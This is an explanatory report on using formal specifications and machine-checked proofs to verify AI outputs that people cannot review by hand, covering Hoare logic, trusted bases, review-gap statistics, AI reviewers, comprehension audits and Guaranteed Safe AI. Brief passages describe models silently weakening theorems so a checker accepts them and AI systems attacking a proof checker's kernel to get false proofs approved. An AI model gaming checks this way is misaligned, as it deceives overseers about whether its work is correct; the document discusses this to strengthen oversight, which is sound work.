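# Formal specifications for checking AI outputs that people cannot review by hand

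## What is a formal specification, and how does a machine check an output against it?

A formal specification is a statement of what an output must or must not do, in a language precise enough for a program to check. The output can be a piece of software, a mathematical proof, or an action that a software agent proposes to take. Computer scientists have worked with formal specifications since the 1960s, but for most of that time only a few projects used them in earnest, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, where errors are serious enough to justify years of expert labour. Interest has widened because AI systems now write code and proofs in quantities that people struggle to read. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it. People would then read the specification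 and would not need to read the code.

A verifier is a program that compares an output with a specification. For software, a specification usually has a precondition, which is what the verifier may assume before the program runs, and a postcondition, which is what must be true when the program finishes. It also helps to separate the success specification (what an acceptable output must achieve) from the failure specification (what an output must never do). Formal verification, in the strict sense, means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

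### A specification for sorting

Sorting a list of numbers is the usual teaching example, since everybody knows that [3, 1, 4, 1] should become [1, 1, 3, 4]. A formal specification of sorting needs two clauses. Let L be the input list and S the program's output.

1. Order: ∀ i, j: i < j → S[i] ≤ S[j]
2. Rearrangement: ∀ v: count(v, S) = count(v, L)

In words, the earlier of any two positions in the output holds a number no larger than the later one, and every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. An exercise from the University of Toronto also defines rearrangement by counting occurrences. Software Foundations' *Sort*, a textbook chapter for the proof assistant Rocq (software for writing proofs and checking them by machine), defines a correct sorting function as one that meets the same two conditions for every list. The verifier needs to assume only that L is a finite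 list of numbers, so the precondition is "true".

Both clauses belong to the success specification. A failure specification might add that the program never writes to memory outside the list and never opens a network connection. The two clauses don't imply either requirement, because a program could sort the list correctly and also copy it to a stranger's server.

Now drop the second clause and consider this program:

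```
sort(L):
    return []
```

If a sorting specification has only the order clause, a program that always returns the empty list passes on every input, because an empty list has no pair out of order. A verifier that approves this program is working correctly. *Week 9*, a chapter from a course on the proof assistant Lean, uses the same case to explain why the rearrangement clause is needed. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not fix the problem, because a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n would meet both requirements, as a slide from the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* shows. If the specification has the rearrangement clause but not the order clause, a program can return its input unchanged.

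Two clauses may not be enough, either. Princeton University's *Sort*, an earlier version of the Rocq chapter, warns students that they can prove a program meets its specification but cannot prove that they have the right specification. Its partial remedy is to define "in order" twice, once by comparing only neighbours and once by comparing every pair, and prove that the two definitions agree. A mistake in one definition would probably make them disagree.

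### Proving a small program correct by hand

Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation now called a Hoare triple and usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program C starts, then the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. Two of Hoare's inference rules are enough for a simple proof.

- Assignment: for Q to be true after x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must be true before. For example, {y ≤ 10} x := y {x ≤ 10}.
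- Composition: from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} one may conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.

The smallest sorting program worth the name puts two variables in order:

```
if x > y then
    t := x;  x := y;  y := t
```

Let a and b be the starting values of x and y, so the precondition is x = a and y = b. The postcondition is that x ≤ y and the pair (x, y) is either (a, b) or (b, a).

Suppose first that x > y is false. Then x ≤ y already, the program changes nothing, and (x, y) is still (a, b), so both clauses hold. Suppose instead that x > y is true. The assignment rule works from the end to the beginning, so one starts with the postcondition and substitutes backwards through the three assignments:

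```
goal at the end:       x ≤ y  and  (x, y) is (a, b) or (b, a)
needed before y := t:  x ≤ t  and  (x, t) is (a, b) or (b, a)
needed before x := y:  y ≤ t  and  (y, t) is (a, b) or (b, a)
needed before t := x:  y ≤ x  and  (y, x) is (a, b) or (b, a)
```

The last line is true at the start. The test gave x > y, hence y ≤ x, and since x = a and y = b, the pair (y, x) is (b, a). That completes the proof, for all numbers at once. (Hoare's paper has no separate rule for "if", but one follows from the rules it has.)

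The same method exposes a common beginner's bug, which is to leave out the spare variable t and write x := y; y := x. Substituting backwards gives the condition that (y, y) must be (a, b) or (b, a) at the start. This is possible only if a = b, but the test has just established that a > b, so the proof fails. It fails only because of the rearrangement clause, since the faulty program leaves two equal numbers, which are in order.

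Proving a loop correct also requires an invariant, a statement that every round of the loop preserves. Hoare illustrated this with a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, then, while y ≤ r, subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds y to the product y × q, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. Hoare's formal proof is twelve lines long, and he called it "excessively tedious".

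He also pointed out that the triple doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, yet the triple is still true, because it only describes what holds if the program finishes. Later tools therefore require a separate argument that it does. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)* gives an example in the verification tool Why3. Insertion sort sorts the tail of the list first and then inserts the head in its proper place. The inserting function has a "requires" line for the precondition (the list it receives is in order), two "ensures" lines for the postcondition, and a "variant" line naming the list. Because the list gets shorter with each call, the function must eventually finish.

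### Four ways of checking

Proof is one way to check a program against a specification, and it has traditionally taken the most effort. The main alternatives differ in how strongly a pass shows that the program meets the specification.

| Way of checking | What a pass guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on chosen inputs | The program was right on those inputs | Little, even for very large systems |
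| Runtime checks | This particular output is right | Some time on every run, and a plan for when the check fails |
| Solvers and model checkers | The program is right on every input, or on every input up to a stated size | Annotations, computing time, and failures that are hard to predict |
| Proofs in a proof assistant | The program is right on every input | Writing the proof, which can be many times longer than the program |

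People don't have to think up each test themselves. In an example from Kiel University, the specification for sorting is a short program, and a tool generates lists and compares the results automatically. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years mainly on formal methods, turned to fuzzing, or large-scale random testing, because he could apply it to projects with millions of lines of code and find bugs that developers actually fixed. But he repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. For example, a sorting program that fails only on lists of more than ten thousand numbers will pass every test on shorter lists.

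A runtime check tells the user whether a particular output is correct, but not whether the program is correct in general. For sorting, this takes little computation. The checker compares neighbours in one pass over the output and counts how often each number occurs in the input and output lists. Often that is all the user needs. However, if the output fails the check, the user still has no sorted list, and if the output is an action in the world, the check has to come before the action takes effect.

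Model checkers explore every state that a finite system can reach. A machine can almost instantly check all 341 lists of at most four entries, where each entry is a number from 0 to 3. But there are about 18 quintillion lists of eight entries from 0 to 255. Researchers have found many ways to shrink such searches, by discarding detail or by treating large sets of states as one formula, but the growth remains exponential in general. Bounded searches are still useful because most mistakes in a design show up in some small case. For example, when Donaldson and his colleagues modelled the rules of two graphics-programming languages, all the soundness and precision problems they found appeared in small cases, and larger searches afterwards turned up no more.

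Solver-based verifiers such as Why3 and Dafny can cover all inputs. The user annotates the program with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the tool turns these into logical formulas. A solver such as Z3, a program that automatically decides whether certain formulas can be true, then looks for a counterexample. This is very convenient when it works, but when it fails, the user may get little hint why. According to Donaldson, just renaming a variable can make a previously successful proof fail or time out, and engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that such brittleness delayed deployments.

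In a proof assistant, the user supplies the argument, which can be as intricate as necessary. *Week 9* does this for insertion sort in Lean. The proof first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it in order, then that the result is a rearrangement of the old list plus the new number. It then uses induction to show that the whole program is correct. Sorting the empty list is trivially correct, and if the program sorts the tail correctly, inserting the head gives a correct result for the whole list. The complete proof takes a page or two. Kleppmann cites a much larger example, the seL4 operating-system kernel, where 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

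### Why the producer must supply the proof

Rice (1953) proved, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, that no universal verifier can take any program and any specification and always answer correctly whether the program meets the specification. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

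"Sorts every list, and always finishes" is a property of this kind, and the argument for it is short. Suppose somebody had a program D that decided it. Take any program A and any input i, and write:

```
T(L):
    run A on i and ignore the result
    return insertion_sort(L)
```

T sorts every list if A finishes on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. So D's result for T would show whether A finishes on i. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it for every A and i.

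The theorem rules out only a general method. Rice added that special methods exist for particular functions, and practical tools rely on such exceptions. Model checkers handle only finitely many states, and solvers may time out or return "unknown". Proof assistants require whoever wrote the program, person or AI, to supply a proof with it, and the checker rejects any program without one. It will also reject some good programs, but that is the better error when the aim is to avoid accepting bad ones.

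### Finding a proof and checking one

This arrangement only helps if checking a proof is much easier than finding it. A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which must either match an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a stated rule. Hoare remarked that his assignment axiom describes a purely syntactic pattern, so it is easy to see whether a given piece of text fits. A checker can test each line without a plan for the whole proof, whereas the person or program searching for a proof has to choose at every step. If each of the twelve lines in Hoare's division proof had ten plausible candidates, there would be a trillion possible sequences to search, but the checker would still read only twelve lines. These numbers are only illustrative, since good provers search far more efficiently and real proofs are far longer.

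*Keel* (2026) uses the asymmetry in the Linux kernel. Users can load small programs into the kernel, which must first make sure that they are safe. With Keel, a program can come with a certificate, which a small checker examines. *Keel* proves in Lean that the checker is logically sound and that its running time and memory use stay within linear bounds.

Producing a proof also takes far more software than checking one. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's proof-generating machinery, including its mathematical library, at millions of lines of code. Lean's kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, has about 5,000 lines. Every proof has to pass the kernel, so a bug in the rest of the code can stop Lean from producing a proof but cannot get an invalid one accepted.

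This is also why an unreliable AI can be a good source of proofs. A language model wastes time when it invents a step, but the checker rejects the step and the model tries again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a researcher in compiler verification, describes an example. An AI coding agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly four days by compiling each attempt, reading the errors and revising, sometimes for hours without supervision. The researcher wrote no proof code but gave hints when the agent got stuck. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months to write by hand.

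The same researcher warns that models may silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. A checker will accept a proof of the weaker theorem, just as it accepts the empty list when the specification omits the rearrangement clause. So the person who wants the guarantee has to control the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a tool for this, called comparator. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the tool builds the proof in a sandbox, then checks that the proof is valid and proves the theorem in the file. The manual recommends comparator for proofs by people who may be trying to cheat, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category.

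### The trusted base

A check's trusted base is everything that must be right for the check to mean anything: the specification, the mathematical model of the environment in which the output will run (the world model), the checker and its logic, and the hardware. *Trust*, a guide to Lean's kernel, goes through these items for Lean. Programs that search for proofs are not part of the trusted base, however complicated they are. The compiler is part of it if someone wants to run the verified program rather than only reason about it.

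*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) stresses that a proof of safety is a proof about a model of execution. That model can differ from the real machine even in integer arithmetic. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when adding 1 to the largest number it can represent: stop, stay at the largest number, or wrap around to zero. A proof that relies on one of these behaviours does not apply to a machine with another.

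The checker is small, but it can still have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug lets someone get a proof of the proposition "False" approved. Every other statement then follows, including the statement that returning an empty list sorts correctly. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in a single week of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), but this bug did not affect comparator. Ramana Kumar found the other, which an attacker could exploit even through comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A later release fixed three more, which OpenAI had reported after AI systems attacked the kernel in tests.

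Solvers are much larger programs, and they have errors too. A verifier typically uses the solver to check whether any counterexample exists, so a wrong "no" means that a faulty program passes. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found such wrong answers in five solvers, including Z3, and soundness defects in three proof checkers. His remedy is to count a solver's answer only if it comes with a certificate that a separately verified checker accepts, and to publish a list of what people must still take on trust. He had AI agents write all the checkers and their proofs, and the checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from a set of 20 software packages.

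Donaldson, who has spent years finding such bugs, is not fully convinced that they are dangerous in practice. Someone making an honest mistake is unlikely to hit on the odd construction that gets a false proof past a kernel, but a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find it. A second, independently written checker helps, since a false proof then has to pass both. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, did not share the bug that Kumar found, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

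Faults often lie outside the code that the proofs cover. *who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs, using a fuzzer. A crafted 156-byte file caused a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The fuzzer also made the program fail through its archive parser, which passed on a size field from the file without validating it. The runtime was part of the trusted base, and nobody had written a specification for the parser.

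## Is human review falling behind what AI produces?

Formal specifications take effort to write, and a check against one is only as good as its trusted base. Few projects would need them if people could read everything that AI systems produce and judge it reliably. The case for specifications therefore rests partly on the claim that human review, in which a person reads an output and decides whether to accept it, is falling behind what AI produces.

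1. AI systems make output grow fast.
2. The time and skill of human reviewers grow slowly.
3. People use output even when nobody has read it.
4. So the share of output in use that anyone has checked is falling.

The speed of the fall depends on two growth rates. Suppose a team can read everything today, its output doubles every d years, and its capacity for review grows by a fraction g each year. After t years, the share it can read is:

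```
share(t) = (1 + g)^t / 2^(t/d)
```

If output doubles every six months and review capacity grows 10% a year, then after two years the team produces 16 times as much and can read 1.21 times as much. It reads 1.21/16 of its output, or about 7.6%. Doubling the number of reviewers at that point would raise the share to about 15%, but it would be back at 7.6% a little over six months later. Slower growth in output changes the result a lot:

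| Output doubles every | Output after two years | Share the team can read |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 7.6% |
| 12 months | 4 times | 30% |
| 18 months | 2.5 times | 48% |

### How fast is output growing?

The fastest growth on record comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Growing eightfold in about sixteen months means doubling every five to six months, so the top row of the table is realistic for at least one company.

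Later figures are higher. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and that productivity rose 45-fold. The 45-fold figure measures the amount of code per engineer, compared with 2024. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is so large that the two figures may not count the same code.

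Lines of code also overstate how much useful work gets done. Anthropic concedes this about its eightfold figure, and when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which discusses an earlier version of the 90% claim, guesses that the real gain for engineers was less than twofold, partly because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value. This weakens the argument about review less than it might seem to, because someone who tries to read everything has to read the low-value code too. But it does suggest that some of the code may not be worth reading.

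Growth is slower outside the AI companies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, or one doubling every 18 months (bottom row of the table).

Survey respondents report an even smaller rise. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before someone merges it.) Two thirds said that pull requests had also become larger.

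### Are reviewers keeping up?

The 10% growth in review capacity is an assumption. Nobody has measured it, but the GitHub data allow a rough check. Bodkin and colleagues counted how many pull requests got a formal review from a person other than the author, and how many comments reviewers left per thousand lines of code. The share with a review hardly changed, staying near 80% for pull requests with no detectable AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. That gap vanished when they weighted the data by contributor. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk. The share of their pull requests that got a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% by 2026, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

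Comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026 the rate was 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the rest. Reviewers still approve changes about as often as before.

Multiplying these rates by the growth in code gives an estimate of total review effort, though only a rough one because it mixes medians with pooled averages. Contributors who used AI wrote about 3.0 times as much code and got 0.36 times as many comments per line, which makes 1.1 times as many comments overall. Regular contributors in general wrote 2.8 times as much code and got 0.46 times as many comments per line, which makes 1.3 times as many overall. An increase of 10–30% over 27 months is close to the 24% that growth of 10% a year would give.

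Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer has less to say if the code has improved or an automated tool has already pointed out the small mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive. But reviewers also report more work. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38% said review had slowed down since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev, in which 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier.

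Reviewing AI output takes skill as well as time, and that skill may be shrinking. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are skills a reviewer needs. On average, they were not significantly faster. The experiments covered people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

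### Do people use output that nobody has read?

The evidence for this premise is the most mixed. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, in which more than 1,100 developers estimated that AI tools account for 42% of the code they commit. 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet fewer than half said they review it before committing, as ITPro reported. Sonar calls the resulting backlog "verification debt".

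However, 82% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it is merged. Committing code records a change in a project's history, often on a private branch, while merging adds it to the version that everyone shares. Both results can therefore be true, because a developer can commit code unread and leave a colleague to examine it before the merge. Both vendors have an interest in the results, since Sonar sells code verification and CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, sells AI code review.

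Some teams won't ship AI-generated code because they can't assess the risk. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) puts their share at 35%. Albee's *AI is writing your code faster than anyone can check it* (2026) cites a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It found that AI coding tools raised their code output by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. This gap could mean that teams are holding code back. But a release can contain any amount of code, so it could also mean that each release is several times larger and nobody has read most of it.

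The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, also held work back by capping submissions in October 2026. A cap limits the load on moderators by turning work away rather than letting it through unchecked.

The premise looks stronger at the AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also describe Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third step, where development is automated and people intervene only when something goes wrong.

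Security flaws show what happens when a fixed number of experts stand between AI output and its users. Anthropic uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and pays six outside security firms to reproduce and assess the findings. The public ledger that Anthropic keeps gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
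| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

People at the outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says human triage is the step that limits the rate. Maintainers had patched the flaws in about 12% of the reports they received. That share should rise, because patches take time. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, including many whose flaws they had not yet patched. The ledger also shows that 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' usual review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for untriaged findings. Some of these may be false alarms, which the maintainers have to identify themselves.

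### Too much to read, or too hard to judge?

A review can fail because there is too much to read or because the output is too hard to judge. Hiring more reviewers helps with the volume, but not if a competent reviewer with plenty of time still can't tell whether the output is right.

In the ledger, the problem is mostly volume. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, so they can evidently reach a judgement, but they can't get to most of the list. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to be the main problem in general for now. The quantity of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the output is beyond human comprehension, which researchers have worried about for years.

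In ordinary code review, volume and difficulty are harder to separate. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of developers said they grasp the intent of the AI-generated code they review but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, blames volume: people can't read it all and do the rest of their job, so they skim. But only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. This is a kind of difficulty, because spending more time on the changed lines won't supply that context. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, which also found that the main bottleneck had shifted from writing code to debugging,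 understanding and maintaining it.

A program that checks outputs against a specification can check as many as computing power allows. When the outputs are too difficult for people to review, however, the program helps only if people find the specification easier to judge than the output.

### People still steer, and they can choose what to read

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence that AI does not yet develop software by itself, but weaker evidence that humans review the code, because someone can steer an AI agent by reacting to its results without ever reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues make the same point about Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. By that definition of "leads", a human still supervises the work, corrects its course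 and approves the outputs, but can do all of this without understanding the outputs.

A more practical reply to the review-gap argument is that nobody needs to read everything. Gill would send changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for review must get human review until their record improves.

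Reading the riskiest changes first could preserve much of the benefit of review. Suppose the team in the example can read only 7.6% of its output, but 10% of its changes carry nearly all the risk. If the team can identify those changes, it can read about three quarters of them, compared with about 7.6% if it picks at random.

The scheme depends on recognising risky changes, and many teams aren't good at this yet. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, and without these records a team can't check whether the changes it labels low-risk really are. A change can also look harmless but be dangerous, particularly if an AI agent has misunderstood the task.

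### AI reviewers

Another response is to have AI review the work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company tested the reviewer retrospectively and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of these bugs through, so catching a third would be a substantial gain. However, the estimate doesn't include false alarms, and the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs.

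An AI reviewer may share the errors of an AI author. If a model misreads a requirement while writing code, it may misread it again while reviewing the code. Suppose that one change in 100 contains a serious fault and that the reviewer misses one fault in five. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's, one change in 500 goes through with a fault, and a second independent reviewer reduces this to one in 2,500. But if the reviewer has the author's blind spots and misses four faults in five, one change in 125 goes through with a fault, and a second copy of the same reviewer may catch almost none of the faults that the first one missed.

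In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that there is no real choice but to use a second instance of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst interviewed by Kerner, thinks AI can help with review but wouldn't let the agent that generated the code be its final validator. Bodkin and colleagues go further and argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it is adequate.

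These are sensible opinions, but they aren't measurements. Anthropic's test doesn't answer the question either, because the company presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers made and missed. The test is therefore evidence that Claude and people miss different bugs, which is a reason to use both, but it is little evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes. A direct test would plant known faults in AI-written code, or collect real ones, and compare which faults the model that wrote the code, other models and human teams miss. Until there are such results, the objection is plausible, but the size of the problem is unknown.

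Keeping a person in the loop may help less than it seems to. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This filters out false alarms but can't uncover faults that the tool never flagged, which are the kind that shared errors would produce.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

Engineers have traditionally used review both to catch bugs and to learn what their colleagues have built. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Someone in this position can still approve changes, but their approval is little assurance that the changes are correct.

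Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure this directly with comprehension audits, which examine what a team understands about a piece of work rather than the work itself. They designed the audits for frontier AI companies, where a flaw in AI-written training code could end up in the next model.

Independent auditors with access to the company's code and experiments first choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display parts of the work, but they have to answer the questions themselves.

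Team members must show that they thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their choices. Good familiarity with the results and their analysis is enough. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. No single person needs to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer each important question.

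The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap, and repeated failures can force it to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

Auditors can examine only a small sample of the work. If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, 90 if 5% would, and 459 if 1% would. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company has broadly lost track of its own work, but they are a poor way to find a single badly understood component. To find one, auditors would have to follow warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments.

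No company has tried the scheme yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. Teams might cram before the meeting, so the scheme gives them little notice. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it, and competition might lead companies to weaken the standard over time. The proposed safeguards are an independent board that hears appeals and oversees the auditors, and ideally a legal requirement that covers all the leading companies.

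Even a perfect audit would not be enough, because people can miss a bug in a program they understand well. The engineers behind the claude.ai incidents, for example, presumably understood their code but still overlooked the bugs.

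## How would specifications take the place of reading outputs?

Reviewers who cannot keep up with an AI's outputs could instead read one specification that applies to all of them. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that Evan Miyazono started in October 2023 with nearly $1 million in funding, set out to build tools for this. Atlas wants people to put their reviewing effort into the specification and let a checker test each output against it.

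Atlas proposes that users (individuals, groups or institutions) first write a specification that lists at least their baseline safety requirements. It may also describe everything else they want from the output. They then question the specification with "non-learned" tools, which are conventional programs such as solvers rather than models trained on data. A separate AI system generates candidate solutions, each with evidence that it meets the specification, and software checks the evidence.

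### World model, specification and verifier

Atlas took its design from David Dalrymple, who was then setting up a research programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the fullest account of it. The position paper's co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

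- The world model has to cover every future effect of the system's outputs that matters to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides through collective deliberation how much risk to allow.
- The verifier shows that the system, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model.

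A specification for sorting needs almost no world model, because it only relates the output to the input. But to show that a switching command won't overload a power line, a verifier needs a description of how the line responds.

The guarantee can be a proof that a violation will never happen, or an upper bound on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Here are three levels from each scale:

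| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited safety properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
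| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least bounds how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. They are less demanding about specifications. Atlas's baseline safety requirements would mostly be at level 3, and the design does not require anyone to reach level 7.

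Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, described the result as a gatekeeper in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by co-author Nora Ammann. The AI system can carry out any computation, but it has to supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand the AI system's inner workings.

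### One output from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rewrite the rules that control who can open patients' records, whenever wards merge or staff move. A rule set may run to thousands of lines. The specification has two clauses, in which allowed(u, p) means that the rules let user u open the record of patient p:

```
failure:  ∀ u, p:  allowed(u, p) → care_team(u, p)
success:  ∀ u, p:  doctor(u) and on_duty(u, ward(p)) → allowed(u, p)
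```

In words, nobody outside a patient's care team can ever open the record, and every doctor on duty on the patient's ward can. One output would then go through these steps:

1. **Agreeing on the specification.** Before any new rules exist, staff use a solver to find out whether the clauses can conflict. It finds a case: a doctor who covers a colleague's shift is on duty on the ward but doesn't belong to the patient's care team. The success clause requires access and the failure clause forbids it, so no rule set could pass. The hospital decides that doctors on duty on a patient's ward count as part of the care team, and it changes the definition.
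2. **Generating a candidate.** The AI system writes a rule set and a proof that it meets both clauses. The proof relies on a world model, which describes how the records software applies the rules and assumes that the staff directory is correct.
3. **Checking.** The first attempt fails. A nurse has moved to another ward, but an old rule still lets her open her former patients' records. The AI system receives the failed step, or a counterexample if the checker can produce one, and tries again.
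4. **Release or rejection.** The hospital installs the first rule set that passes. The rejected ones never reach the records software, and until something passes, the old rules stay in force.
5. **Escalation.** If the AI system still has no valid proof after, say, twenty attempts, a member of staff looks into it. The rules may be wrong, the proof may be too hard to find, or the specification may contain another conflict.

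People have read the two clauses, the definitions of terms such as "care team" and "on duty", and the assumptions in the world model, but not the thousands of lines. They need to read the assumptions carefully. If someone left last week and the directory still lists them on a care team, they can still open the records even though every step works as intended.

The old rules can serve as a backup only briefly, because a newly hired doctor can't open any records until new rules pass. In some systems, blocking an output without replacing it is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car needs a controller the whole time it is moving. They want such systems to have a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state.

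### The same argument for software

Kleppmann compares AI-generated code to the machine code a compiler produces. Programmers rarely look at machine code, and he thinks they could stop looking at AI-generated code too if it came with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this way of producing software "vericoding".

Kleppmann's argument is mainly economic. For most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of proving that there are none, mostly because proofs take so much work and partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, they become the less expensive option for a great deal of software, and the hard part becomes stating the right properties to prove.

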